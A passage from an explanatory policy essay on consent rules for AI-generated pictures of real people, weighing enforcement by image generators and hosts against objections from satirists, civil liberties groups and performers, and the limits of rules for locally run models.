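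The company should enforce the clauses at different stages. The generator can block sexual pictures by default and ask for confirmation only when a user says the person depicted agreed. It can also block the most obviously degrading scenes. When a picture is generated, the company usually can't tell whether an illness is real or who will see a fake speech, so enforcing those clauses depends mostly on complaints to whoever hosts the picture. In the worked example, almost none of the people making the 9,000 harmless pictures would have to prove anything.

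### Costs and objections

Some of the burdens fall on people who have done nothing wrong. The surgeon who wants to show a patient a picture of her reconstructed chest would need her to confirm to the company that she agrees, and she may not want the company to know about her operation. The filter would still block some innocent pictures. Staff would have to decide whether a cartoon of a minister as a pig is about his policies, and they would sometimes decide badly.

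Satirists could object that the clause on sexual pictures has no exception for politics. It would forbid the video of the prime minister in bed with the owner of a hospital chain, even if it were a cartoon. Satirists could make the same point by showing the two in pyjamas, but they may reasonably resent a company deciding how they make the joke.

Civil liberties groups would worry about the clause on advertisements and speech, particularly if a legislature adopted it. In *Tell Congress*, an appeal from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Trendacosta (2026) argues that the NO FAKES Act would add another layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the real privacy harms of replicas. The combined rule is narrower than that bill, but a cautious website may still remove whatever somebody complains about. A host could reduce this risk by reviewing complaints before removing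 anything, as YouTube does. YouTube still allowed parody and satire when it offered its detection tool to politicians and journalists, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026).

Many performers would find the rule too weak. In late 2026 Kate Winslet, Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen and other actors signed an open letter demanding "personality rights", according to TechRadar's *Hollywood actors demand 'urgent' AI deepfake action*. The combined rule would let fans put any of them in a silent, harmless scene without asking. Extending the consent clause to all realistic video of living people would answer this objection, but it would also require permission for the birthday video. Most people in the survey by Brigham and colleagues accepted harmless videos of that kind.

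The colleague pictured on the Moon might object too, perhaps because she dislikes strangers using her face. The rule gives her no grounds for complaint unless the picture is used as an advertisement. A company could let people like her register a general refusal, but it would then have to compare every uploaded photograph with a database of faces, which would itself be a serious intrusion.

Companies cannot enforce their rules on people who run a model on their own computers. Hoag and colleagues ran three openly available models this way, and none refused any of their requests. A man who uses such a model to make a sexual fake at home and shows it to nobody faces no filter or consent check, so only a law against making such pictures, like England's, applies to him.
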